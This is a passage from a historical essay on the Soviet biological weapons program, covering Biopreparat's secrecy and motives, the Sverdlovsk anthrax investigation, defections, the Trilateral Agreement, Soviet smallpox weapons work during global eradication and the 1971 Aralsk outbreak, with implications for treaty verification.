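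The real number who knew was probably well above 30, because people can draw their own conclusions. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that you would have had to be practically a babe in arms not to understand what the work was for. When Alibek was recruited for "biological defense", he assumed he was not hearing the whole truth, and some of his classmates guessed that he was headed for secret biological research. Zilinskas nevertheless believes that most employees did not know the ultimate purpose of their work. Asking them is unlikely to settle the question, because people who helped to make illegal weapons have an obvious reason to deny knowing. A technician who only suspected the purpose would also have had little evidence to give a foreign government.

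### Keeping employees quiet

Every institute had two departments of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, which controlled security, documents and all communications. The KGB also had people in the surrounding towns. Institutes had post office box numbers instead of addresses. When Alibek opened his first letter of assignment, he expected a job in Moscow but found only a box number. Later he carried two internal passports, one identifying him as a civilian employee and the other giving his military rank. For construction, Biopreparat had a secret contract to use convicts serving ten years or more, who were easy to isolate.

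Melman had hoped that citizens would report violations to inspectors by ordinary mail. Alibek's experience suggests how difficult that would have been. About four months into his training, he wanted to leave. He took a five-hour train ride to Kirov to mail a letter to his father, because the KGB was less likely to open it there, and he still kept the wording vague. His father, a wounded war veteran, asked the defense minister to post his son closer to home. The minister replied that the country could not spare him, and Alibek stayed in the program for about sixteen more years.

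To report a violation, employees also needed to know that their work was banned. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the Convention had entered into force but did not print Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones.

Accounts differ on what staff heard about the Convention. According to Leitenberg's slides, scientists at the Defense Ministry's institutes knew about it, and their superiors assured them that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about it. But Alibek remembers a KGB officer at Omutninsk telling him, in a five-minute private interview, that both superpowers had signed a treaty banning biological weapons and that the Americans were believed to be lying. Because Alibek and his fellow recruits were military officers, the KGB may have been franker with them than with civilians.

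Alibek believed what he heard. He writes that this was the only time any official raised a question of ethics with him. The KGB had made sure he learned of the treaty together with a reason to ignore it. Weimar Germany had kept its rearmament secret partly because so many Germans approved of it, and scientists who think they are catching up with a cheating enemy may likewise keep quiet with little need for threats.

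### Secrecy at the top

Soviet leaders kept the program secret from most of their own government. Papers of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, refer to it only as "Special Problems". Zilinskas writes that it had a higher classification than the nuclear program, because nuclear weapons were legal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former senior Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, in which the word "biological" does not appear.

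The slides list only four people who "know everything" around 1990: Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader; Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister; Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB; and Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defense industry. Leitenberg adds that officials of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, presumably knew as well, so the list covers only top leaders.

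Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew of the illegal program, and he repeatedly denied it to Western leaders. But he may not have known everything about it. Zaikov sent him a three-page memorandum on the program in May 1990 that contained some false information, and Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo.

The Foreign Ministry had to defend the Soviet record on biological weapons, though the military told it very little about them. In 1990 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, had to seek out information before he could deal with his American counterpart. Some of his staff worked out the truth anyway. That same year, Alibek brought Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, a reply to British and American accusations written by Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission. Karpov said he knew what Alibek did and that "none of what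 is written here is true".

This kind of secrecy makes it harder for a treaty partner to judge a denial. Negotiators who meet for years may well judge each other's honesty correctly, but a Soviet diplomat could sincerely deny that Biopreparat made weapons and still be wrong. Even if the Americans correctly judged that the diplomat was honest, they would have learned nothing about the work at Biopreparat's Obolensk laboratory.

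### Why Moscow wanted the program

No outsider has seen the papers in which Soviet leaders decided on the expansion. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' review of their book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen scientists from the program, along with dozens of other sources. They could not definitively establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them on. The officers who ran the military side have either kept silent or denied there was anything to explain. Most of the testimony therefore comes from scientists, and we should expect it to give them a large part in the story.

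For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, with Stalin's support, had suppressed genetics in the Soviet Union, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically skillful biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new genetics was vital for biological weapons and would need large, long-term state support. Zilinskas's source for this memorandum is Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected in 1989 and who had only heard about it from friends. Zilinskas also repeats a remark attributed to Ovchinnikov, that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would pay for one weapon, and acknowledges that it may be apocryphal.

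Still, nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. A later director of Ovchinnikov's institute, who had no wish to incriminate him, also credited him with persuading the leadership to fund a large program across many institutes, though the director called its subject "biosecurity". The plan also worked for civilian science, since a 1974 government decree promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The evidence that scientists promoted weapons work to get research money is about as strong as interviews can make it.

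The military's own interest is less clear. General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ weapons program since the 1950s, believed in it passionately. But in the late 1960s it was producing so little that commanders considered closing it, and many of them thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas argues that genetic engineering gave Smirnov a way to win them over, because the General Staff wanted almost any technology it thought the Americans were acquiring. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most such decisions to the military. Zilinskas's argument is plausible, but he bases it on how the Soviet military chose other weapons. Alibek writes that the generals were skeptical of germs they could not see and wanted weapons that exploded. In his slides, Leitenberg describes the Defense Ministry as unenthusiastic about the decision and says it partly continued with the old methods.

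The treaty may have made the program more attractive. The United States had just destroyed its germ weapons, and Western armies were unlikely to prepare for weapons they thought no longer existed. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among the reasons for going ahead. He thinks planners hoped to surprise the United States, above all in a nuclear war, because disease would make it much harder to recover afterward. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, described the Soviet signing of the treaty as plain deception.

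One difficulty with this explanation is that Soviet delivery systems, Leitenberg found, could have attacked Alaska but not the rest of the American mainland. That leaves Europe and China as the likely targets. Many of the program's former scientists named China, though none had the clearance to see war plans. A weapon that nobody knows about also cannot deter anybody, so secrecy made sense only if someone expected to use the weapons. Leitenberg also considers the less rational possibility that the program had run out of control, since only a few officials set policy and nobody outside their circle could ask what all the factories were for.

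Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. In August 1972 a delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were about to become cancer research centers. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because visitors to an empty building cannot tell whether the work has moved elsewhere. Soviet officials later alleged that it had moved to universities and private companies. In 1970 a US Army journal had also openly published an article on weapons that might harm some ethnic groups more than others. A Soviet journal would almost never have run such an article unless the government approved of the idea, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers assumed the same of the American one.

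An American disinformation campaign encouraged these suspicions until 1971, though Leitenberg found no sign that it influenced the decision. Zilinskas thinks senior Soviet intelligence officials must have known that the American program was over. If so, fear of American cheating probably persuaded the people who carried out the Soviet program more than those who ordered it.

Ovchinnikov's search for funds is the motive supported by the most testimony, and it explains why the expansion came just as genetic engineering was becoming possible. But molecular biologists had no use for reserve factories that could produce weapons on the eve of a war. Leitenberg takes those factories as a sign that someone in the military seriously intended to use the weapons, although he does not know against whom.

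## How Biopreparat was exposed and what exposure achieved

The first strong evidence against the Soviet program came from an accident. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. Western newspapers reported the outbreak in early 1980. American agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had released anthrax into the air, while Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

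American and British intelligence already suspected that the laboratory, called Compound 19, was a germ weapons site. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile from a Washington nonprofit, they also suspected Omutninsk, the supposed pesticide complex where Alibek trained. They could not confirm either suspicion. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven protests about Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry answered that Washington was harming the Convention and destroying détente.

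### The meat story

The Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, was plausible. Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals, and it had been present in the Sverdlovsk region since before the 1917 revolution. Sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that April. During the outbreak, officials put up posters warning people about uninspected meat and confiscated and burned such meat at highway checkpoints.

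Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been asking Moscow to let independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. In 1986 he was invited to Moscow instead to meet four doctors who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. Two of them visited the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases (79 intestinal and 17 affecting only the skin) and 64 deaths. Meselson and several colleagues thought afterward that the doctors had made a plausible case, but that it needed more evidence.

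This looks naive now, but much of what they heard was true. The number of deaths was almost right, and the dead livestock were real. The explanation of how people had caught the disease was false, and nobody could check it without going to Sverdlovsk.

### Mapping the victims

Meselson's team got there in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union broke up, and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from other sources. A member of parliament gave them a list of 68 dead, which the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. The team also read names off gravestones and obtained pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.

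Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, mapped where each victim had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 patients whose home and workplace they knew, they placed 60 in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

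The team then compared the map with wind records from the city's airport. Five of the victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended military reserve classes at an army base just south of Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, 2 April, and the first known victim fell ill on 4 April. Between those dates, the wind blew along the strip only on Monday. During the rest of April, it blew from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings.

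Tainted meat cannot explain this pattern, because it would have sickened people wherever they ate it. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. One objection was that a leak at Compound 19 should have caused many more cases right beside the compound. Meselson and colleagues replied that a cloud widens as it thins, so the number of cases need not fall quickly with distance. They could not explain why none of the known victims was younger than 24.

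Meselson called the result "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. It proved that the anthrax came from the compound and that the official Soviet explanation was false, but it did not by itself prove a breach of the Convention. The amount released may have been very small, and officials at the compound said they had been developing a vaccine, which the Convention allows. The team wrote that they did not yet know what work was going on at the compound or what caused the leak. Alibek, who did not work there, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

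Most of the evidence had existed since 1979. The wind records were in an American archive, and many people in Sverdlovsk knew who had died and where they had worked, but outsiders had no way to ask them. Local doctors began to question the meat story in the Russian press in 1990, and a doctor from the anthrax ward co-wrote the study. Even Pyotr Burgasov, a former deputy health minister who had defended the meat story abroad, gave the team documents about the dead livestock, which fit the wind records better than the meat story. This was societal verification, but it came more than a decade late, after the society had opened.

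### Pasechnik's defection

By the time Meselson reached Sverdlovsk, Western governments had much better evidence of a violation. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's Leningrad institute, defected to Britain. Over several months of questioning, he described a program much larger than British or American intelligence had thought.

No high-level insider had escaped before him. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, draws on interviews with more than a hundred Soviet bioweapons scientists and reports that many objected to the work but thought they could not quit without extreme consequences, and that one vomited within minutes of learning what it was for. Some of these objections may be hindsight, but the scientists could not have taken them to a reporter or a legislator, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel overseas.

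Pasechnik's case gives a rough check on the invented figures in the earlier examples for the chance that an insider will expose a secret. NTI estimates that Biopreparat had about 9,000 key scientists and engineers at its height. If one of them exposed it, the rate was one in 9,000, close to the assumed one in 10,000. But a single defection is a weak basis for a rate, and many of the 9,000 may not have known enough to expose anything. The examples also didn't include a time period, and this exposure took fifteen years.

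Before Pasechnik left, Moscow had already started to cut back the program because negotiations on a chemical weapons ban had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors visiting Soviet plants. By November 1986, according to lecture slides published by CISSM, the Politburo was discussing a schedule for destroying the germ weapons stockpile and the equipment for filling bombs. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research never stopped. The prospect of inspections still did more to curb the program than the Convention had done without inspectors, although destroying the stockpile also destroyed evidence.

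### A quiet protest

In May 1990 the United States and Britain delivered a joint protest in Moscow. They told the Soviets that they hoped to settle the matter without a public discussion. Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, told Alibek that the Soviet reply was untrue, and Alibek later called it "a lie from beginning to end". Karpov could not stop the lie. In January his ministry had clashed with the defense minister over the Sverdlovsk cover-up and had backed down.

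President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and their foreign ministers then raised the matter with the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev first said that he did not know and would find out, then that there were no such weapons, and added that he had heard the Americans had some. British officials were tough, but Bush, if the Soviet records are accurate, kept saying that he was not sure.

The two governments did not want to weaken Gorbachev. He was losing Eastern Europe and the Baltic republics, and by late 1990 he was relying more on the KGB and the military, the institutions that were deceiving him about the program. NTI notes that Washington nevertheless publicly accused Moscow of violating the Convention, first in its 1990 compliance report and again at a 1991 conference of the Convention's members.

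There was a reasonable case for avoiding a public fight over germ weapons. Gorbachev was agreeing to destroy tens of thousands of tanks, along with nuclear missiles, and a public fight might have endangered those more important agreements. But keeping the dispute private meant the investigation relied on exchanges in which the program's own managers could draft the answers.

British and American experts visited suspected Soviet sites in 1991, and a Soviet team visited American ones in return. Soviet officials denied every violation at their own sites, then accused the United States of continuing its weapons program. The visitors had trouble disproving either claim while there, because peaceful and military work look alike.

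The American visit did persuade Alibek, a member of the Soviet team. In his memoir, he describes concluding that the Americans really had given up their program. He left Biopreparat in 1992 and defected to the United States that fall. He knew more about the whole organization than Pasechnik did, and he warned the Americans that Russia was continuing parts of its program.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Agreement

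Boris Yeltsin, the president of the new Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak. In early 1992, under American pressure, he acknowledged the weapons program he had inherited, and in April issued a decree to end it. The next month a Russian newspaper quoted him saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the anthrax deaths.

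No Soviet leader had gone nearly that far. But Yeltsin left much of the disarmament work to people who had run the program. He chose Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons program, to head the commission overseeing disarmament, and that September Kuntsevich publicly doubted that the anthrax had come from the military compound. Yeltsin also promised to fire Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, but never did. He complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies and that he could not find out what was happening. James Goodby, an American ambassador, compared him to the Wizard of Oz and said Yeltsin did not run his own government.

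After another scientist defected from Pasechnik's old institute, Washington and London pressed for a formal agreement. In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain reached what became known as the Trilateral Agreement in Moscow. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Convention, and it promised access to both military and civilian sites. Visits to nonmilitary sites over the next two years confirmed what the Americans and British believed about the program.

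The visits to the Russian military institutes never happened. The agreement gave all three countries reciprocal rights, and Russian negotiators used theirs to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and procedures before anyone entered a military site, arguing that the lack of such rules had led to false accusations after earlier visits. Each demand was defensible on its own, since any government would want rules for foreign inspectors and the United States had accepted reciprocity. But Russian defense officials also kept reversing what Russian diplomats had agreed to, which suggests that they wanted delay more than access to the American laboratories.

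Equal rights had favored Washington in the Open Skies proposal, but here they gave the Russian military a respectable way to keep its secrets. Western governments also had other business with Yeltsin and gave the issue less attention over time. By 1996 he had told President Clinton to stop bothering him about the subject, and the process ended without a finding on whether Russia was complying.

It is hard to say how much of the disarmament came from exposure. The Soviet Union had removed the bomb-filling equipment and destroyed the stockpile between 1989 and 1991, on a schedule that the Politburo had begun to discuss before anyone defected. Exposure more clearly produced the admission, the visits to Biopreparat and, later, foreign money to help Russia convert old weapons laboratories. It did not open the military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. According to the slides, as of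 2013 the three institutes' work since 1992 remained an unresolved question, and Russia had never given the full account of the Soviet program that the Convention's declarations call for.

### Accusations since then

The US government still believes that Russia is violating the Convention. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports that the State Department found Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to meet their commitments. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) includes a separate entry on Russia under biological weapons.

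Russia says it has no stockpile and does no illegal work. When the United States published its findings in 2021, the Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence" and called the report "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Soviet diplomats made similar denials about Sverdlovsk, and they were wrong. That is a reason to distrust the current denial, but it isn't evidence of what the institutes are doing now. Outsiders cannot find out while the buildings are closed to them, and American agencies can rarely publish their best evidence without endangering its source.

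Russia has made accusations of its own. In 2022 it became the first country to use the Convention's procedure for complaining to the UN Security Council, with a debunked claim about biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In May 2026 its representative in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological program in Ukraine. *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* (2026), published by the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, notes that Germany had failed to submit its annual declaration for the first time in 40 years. The paper treats this as grounds for suspicion, but it also argues that without verification the Convention is becoming a place to trade political accusations. It is right about that, because the Convention has no inspectors who could clear an honest government or expose a dishonest one.

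In October 2026 an employee's death at a Russian plague research institute in Siberia revived some of the old problems. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes conflicting official accounts. Washington warned Moscow that withholding details went against Russia's international health obligations, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The stated fear was that a disease might spread, and the reports do not point to weapons work. But when a government withholds details of such a death, outsiders find it hard to tell an ordinary laboratory accident from something worse.

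### Talks on verification

The United States had opposed a verification system for the Convention since 2001. On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the Convention's members to worry less about the details and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was less favourable. CBW Events (2025) reported that American officials held an event on the proposal in Geneva that December and that many aspects were still unresolved.

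Any AI system used for verification will need evidence to analyze. A computer could have matched the locations of the Sverdlovsk victims to the wind direction in seconds, but the KGB had the hospital records, and foreign scientists could not get the victims' names and addresses until after the Soviet Union collapsed. AI could make better use of satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, which a closed society controls less completely, but it could not interview the families or look inside Compound 19.

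Separate talks have continued in Geneva since 2022, when the Convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and put verification back on the agenda. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a result. In *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings, describes broad support for the draft but recent objections from Iran and Russia. The United States has questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding, and India wants any measures to apply equally to all members.

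By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, at least informally, but none of it counts until they accept the whole document. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If adopted, the draft would create another working group to discuss verification, but it would not send inspectors to Russia or anywhere else. Members still disagree about what the new group should discuss.

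## Soviet smallpox weapons work during the global eradication campaign

For about twenty years, Soviet doctors helped rid the world of smallpox while the Soviet military worked on smallpox as a weapon. Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which was only a set of promises and which Biopreparat violated, the smallpox campaign was a joint project in which countries shared vaccine, laboratories and experts. The campaign is therefore the closest historical match to the fear that a member of a joint AI project might run a secret program alongside it.

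### What the Soviet Union gave

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a virologist and Soviet deputy health minister, went to Minneapolis for the annual meeting of the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO). According to the history site Bunk, Moscow had not sent a delegation since the WHO's founding ten years earlier. Zhdanov opened with a letter from Thomas Jefferson to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, and called for a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox. Until then the WHO had only urged governments to fight the disease themselves. *The story of Viktor Zhdanov*, published by Works in Progress, explains that other ministers were doubtful because earlier campaigns against hookworm and yellow fever had failed. But the Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox from its vast territory by 1936, and in June the Assembly adopted a resolution in favor of eradication.

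The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine that same year. Over the next two decades it supplied more than 1.5 billion doses to 45 countries, according to *40 Years without Smallpox* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2017). The Institute of Viral Preparations in Moscow taught foreign specialists to make the vaccine, trained Soviet experts before they left for countries where smallpox was still common, and became home to an international reference center for the disease. Both authors work at Vector, once Biopreparat's virus institute, and may be inclined to present the Soviet role favorably. But 45 countries received the vaccine, so a large exaggeration would be easy to expose.

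The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The disease had killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century.

The Soviet Union had good reason to want smallpox eradicated, because travelers kept bringing it back into the country. In 1959 a traveler arriving from India infected 46 people in Moscow. Public health and diplomacy are enough to explain the Soviet contribution, without supposing that anyone designed it as cover for a weapon.

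### The weapon

Alibek and Handelman write that the Soviet Union opened its first smallpox weapons factory near Zagorsk, outside Moscow, in 1947, and that in the 1970s the military ordered a standing stockpile of twenty tons. Tucker and Zilinskas (2002), in *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan*, date the start of weapons work later. They write that the Defense Ministry took over an institute at Zagorsk in 1954, that its scientists first worked on improving smallpox vaccination, and that the order to develop weapons came in the 1960s. Their source for that order, however, is Alibek's memoir.

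The figure of twenty tons comes from Alibek alone, but the evidence that the weapon existed is much better. Vladimir Pasechnik, the institute director who defected in 1989, told British intelligence about Soviet work with smallpox. Sergei Popov, who did research at Biopreparat for more than 16 years, says the military developed a smallpox weapon in the early 1970s and tested it. The CISSM lecture slides also list smallpox among the weapons of the pre-1972 program.

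Making smallpox weapons was legal under international law for most of the eradication campaign. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned using germ weapons in war but not making them, and the Biological Weapons Convention took effect only in March 1975, about two and a half years before the last natural case of smallpox.

After eradication, the WHO wanted as few laboratories as possible to keep the virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov count four in 1981 and two from 1984, one in Atlanta and one at the Institute of Viral Preparations in Moscow. But Alibek writes that in 1988 the Soviet military still had tons of smallpox in underground bunkers, a stockpile that, if he is right, was missing from the official list.

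### Zhdanov's two roles

In his CISSM slides, Milton Leitenberg lists Zhdanov, Aleksandr Baev and a scientist named Scriabin alongside Yuri Ovchinnikov as the scientists behind the 1971 memorandum that urged the Central Committee to apply the new genetics to germ weapons. The memorandum came thirteen years after Zhdanov's speech in Minneapolis.

Zilinskas credits only Ovchinnikov, and the memorandum is still secret. The evidence for Zhdanov's later role is stronger. By 1973 he chaired a government council on molecular biology and genetics, and his deputy, Igor Domaradskij, described the council in a memoir as the "brains" of the weapons program. Capital Research Center, an American advocacy group, quotes the memoir in *Deception & Misdirection*, but Domaradskij was in a position to know.

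None of these accounts connects Zhdanov with weapons when he proposed eradication in 1958, or with the smallpox weapon that the military already had by 1971. He left the health ministry in 1961 to concentrate on research, according to WordDisk's *Viktor Zhdanov*, an encyclopedia entry. He seems to have promoted eradication sincerely and later to have helped run a weapons program that included smallpox. Foreign colleagues who trusted him because of his eradication work were right about that work, but they could not have learned about the council from it.

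### The strain from India

Alibek and Handelman make the most direct claim that the weapons program took something from the eradication campaign. They write that after the 1959 Moscow outbreak, the Soviet government sent a medical team to India to help eliminate smallpox. By their account, KGB agents went with the team and brought back a strain that suited the military better than those it already had. Within a few years it was the main Soviet smallpox weapon, named India-1967 for the year scientists isolated it.

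Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov confirm part of this account. They write that the Russian collection contained a strain from a 1967 outbreak in India, and that scientists at Vector had sequenced its genome by mid-1992. The scientists presented the results at an international conference. But a reference center is supposed to collect strains from outbreaks, so the strain's presence in Moscow proves nothing about the KGB or the military.

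Alibek is the only source for the rest. He joined the program years later, so he must have learned from others how the strain arrived, though he was better placed to know which strain the military used. His account is plausible, but researchers have rejected his claim about germ warheads for long-range missiles, and this account needs confirmation from a second source.

Even if the story is true, the work in India gave the Soviet military at most a better choice of strains for its smallpox weapon. By Alibek's own account, the military had been making one since 1947, and the Moscow outbreak had already brought an Indian strain to Soviet doctors.

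### The outbreak at Aralsk

In the late summer of 1971, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a city of about 50,000 people on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had not reported a case for ten years. The evidence includes a secret report that Soviet health officials wrote at the time. The director of a Kazakh medical institute gave it to American researchers in 2001, and Tucker and Zilinskas published it in translation.

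Ten people fell ill, and the three who had never been vaccinated died. Doctors did not recognize smallpox until late September, about six weeks after the first case. They then vaccinated nearly the whole city in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds of people and stopped almost all traffic in and out. An international agreement required the Soviet Union to report the outbreak to the WHO, but it did not.

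The first patient was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist on a research ship, the *Lev Berg*. The officials thought she had probably caught smallpox at one of the ship's ports of call. They also considered whether the disease had come north with trade from Afghanistan, where it was still common. They did not list Vozrozhdeniye Island, the military's germ weapons test site in the middle of the Aral Sea, as a possible source.

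Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, telephoned the woman in May 2002. She told him that only men were allowed ashore, that she had never left the ship, and that she had felt well until she got home on 11 or 12 August. Smallpox symptoms usually appear about 13 days after infection, so she was probably exposed on 29 or 30 July. Zelicoff calculated that the ship was probably south of the island on about 30 July, and the wind there usually blows from the north. He concluded that a weapons test had infected her.

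Pyotr Burgasov, the former Soviet deputy health minister who had defended the tainted meat story about Sverdlovsk, had already said much the same. He told a Moscow newspaper in November 2001 that a smallpox test on the island had infected a technician on a passing research ship. He said he had reported this to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, who ordered him not to say another word about it. Burgasov is a poor witness, since he wrongly said that everyone infected had died and, as RFE/RL notes, gave no year. But his statement incriminated the program he had lied to protect in the Sverdlovsk case.

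Tucker and Zilinskas published other experts' responses to Zelicoff's analysis. Janet Gilsdorf, a physician, thought the timing fit a weapons test but did not rule out another source. Jack Woodall, an epidemiologist, found inconsistent dates in the Soviet report and a mention of a friend of the woman's who had fallen ill a day before her, but the woman remembered nobody else on board being sick. A second case might point to an infection in port, but it would also fit a test, because the two had been casting nets from the boat together.

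Fewer people accepted Zelicoff's further suggestion that the military had a special strain able to defeat the vaccine. D. A. Henderson, who had led the WHO's campaign, accepted the outbreak as more evidence of Soviet weapons work but saw no sign of an unusual virus. Five of the seven vaccinated patients were adults, and the protection from a childhood vaccination fades. Gilsdorf noted that one of the five had received the vaccine only two and a half years earlier, but she thought a weak vaccine was the more likely explanation. Ronald Atlas and Richard Clover pointed out that mass vaccination had helped to stop the outbreak, which is hard to explain if the vaccine did not work. Orent (2002) thought the Aralsk strain might have been the one from India, but nobody has shown that it was.

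A weapons test is the best explanation of the outbreak, though the evidence for it is circumstantial, as Rigdon and Fricker also conclude. Records from the island could settle the question, and samples from the patients might too, if any survive in the Russian collection.

Zelicoff considered the failure to tell the WHO suspicious in itself. It is weak evidence of a weapon, because the Soviet Union also often hid ordinary epidemics that spoiled its image. Outsiders could not have told from the silence alone which it was hiding. Other communist governments did not always hide outbreaks. When a pilgrim brought smallpox to Yugoslavia in 1972, causing 175 cases and 35 deaths, the WHO published a study of the outbreak the following year.

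Tucker and Zilinskas found no sign that American intelligence detected the Aralsk outbreak, and it apparently learned of Soviet smallpox weapons only from Pasechnik, 18 years later. The Institute of Viral Preparations, a WHO partner that trained experts for the eradication campaign, probably did know about the outbreak. Peter Jahrling, a US Army scientist, wrote that one of its specialists had taken part in the investigation. The institute's staff may not have known about the weapons test, however.

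### What taking part was worth

The campaign gave the Soviet Union three things that a weapons program could use. It provided access to samples, if Alibek is right about India. It also gave Soviet scientists practice in handling the virus and studying outbreaks, and some of this expertise may have reached the military, although these sources do not document a transfer. Finally, it improved the country's reputation. Alibek writes that sponsoring vaccination in poor countries won Moscow admirers everywhere. A country that had donated more than a billion doses of vaccine was also not an obvious suspect. But American intelligence missed much of the rest of the Soviet germ weapons program, so this reputation was probably not the main reason it missed the smallpox work.

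Eradication also made the weapon more dangerous. Once the disease was gone, the WHO recommended that all countries stop vaccinating, and each year more people grew up without immunity. According to Alibek and Handelman, Soviet planners put smallpox on the list of weapons to improve between 1981 and 1985 soon after eradication was announced. Some commanders were reluctant to spend much on it because they thought they were already ahead of other countries. The Soviet population was losing its immunity too, which made a contagious weapon riskier for the Soviet Union itself.

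The eradication campaign had no mandate to look for weapons work. Its staff searched for sick people, and a commission certified that the disease had stopped spreading, neither of which required a visit to Zagorsk. When WHO experts did enter a Biopreparat institute, they came to review a genome-sequencing project. In December 1990 a WHO committee approved a Soviet plan to sequence the smallpox genome, which would preserve the information if governments destroyed the last stocks of the virus. Yuri Kalinin, a deputy minister and the head of Biopreparat, was one of the two officials who had signed the plan. The United States and Britain had protested about Biopreparat seven months before the committee's approval, but the protest was still private. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov report that in May 1991 a WHO commission inspected the laboratory at Vector that would do the sequencing and approved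 the work.

### The campaign succeeded anyway

The secret Soviet weapons program did not prevent the campaign from eradicating smallpox, and no evidence has emerged that the Soviet Union ever used its smallpox weapon in war. If the other members had refused to work with Moscow until they could rule out such a weapon, they would have lost the largest early donor of vaccine and gained very little. The Soviet military already had the virus and could have kept it whether or not the Soviet Union joined the campaign.

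Cooperation could survive this much deception partly because member countries did not have to trust the Soviet Union about the results. Each could see for itself whether the vaccine worked and whether its people were still catching smallpox. The Soviet Union also gained from eradication like every other country, and keeping a weapon gave it no reason to send less vaccine.

The outbreak in Aralsk endangered the campaign more than the stockpile did, because there the weapons program and its secrecy interfered with the joint work itself. The WHO needed to know about every outbreak to trace where the disease had come from and where it might spread next. If one infected passenger had left Aralsk by train before the doctors closed the city, other countries might have had to fight an epidemic whose source Moscow had strong reasons to hide. Local doctors prevented that with vaccine and quarantine,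 the methods the campaign was using elsewhere.

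## Iraq: a weapons program missed before 1991 and one imagined in 2003

The Soviet germ weapons program went uninspected for most of its history. In Iraq, inspectors visited about twice a year through the 1980s but missed the nuclear weapons program. They discovered how much they had missed in 1991. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

### Counting what Iraq declared

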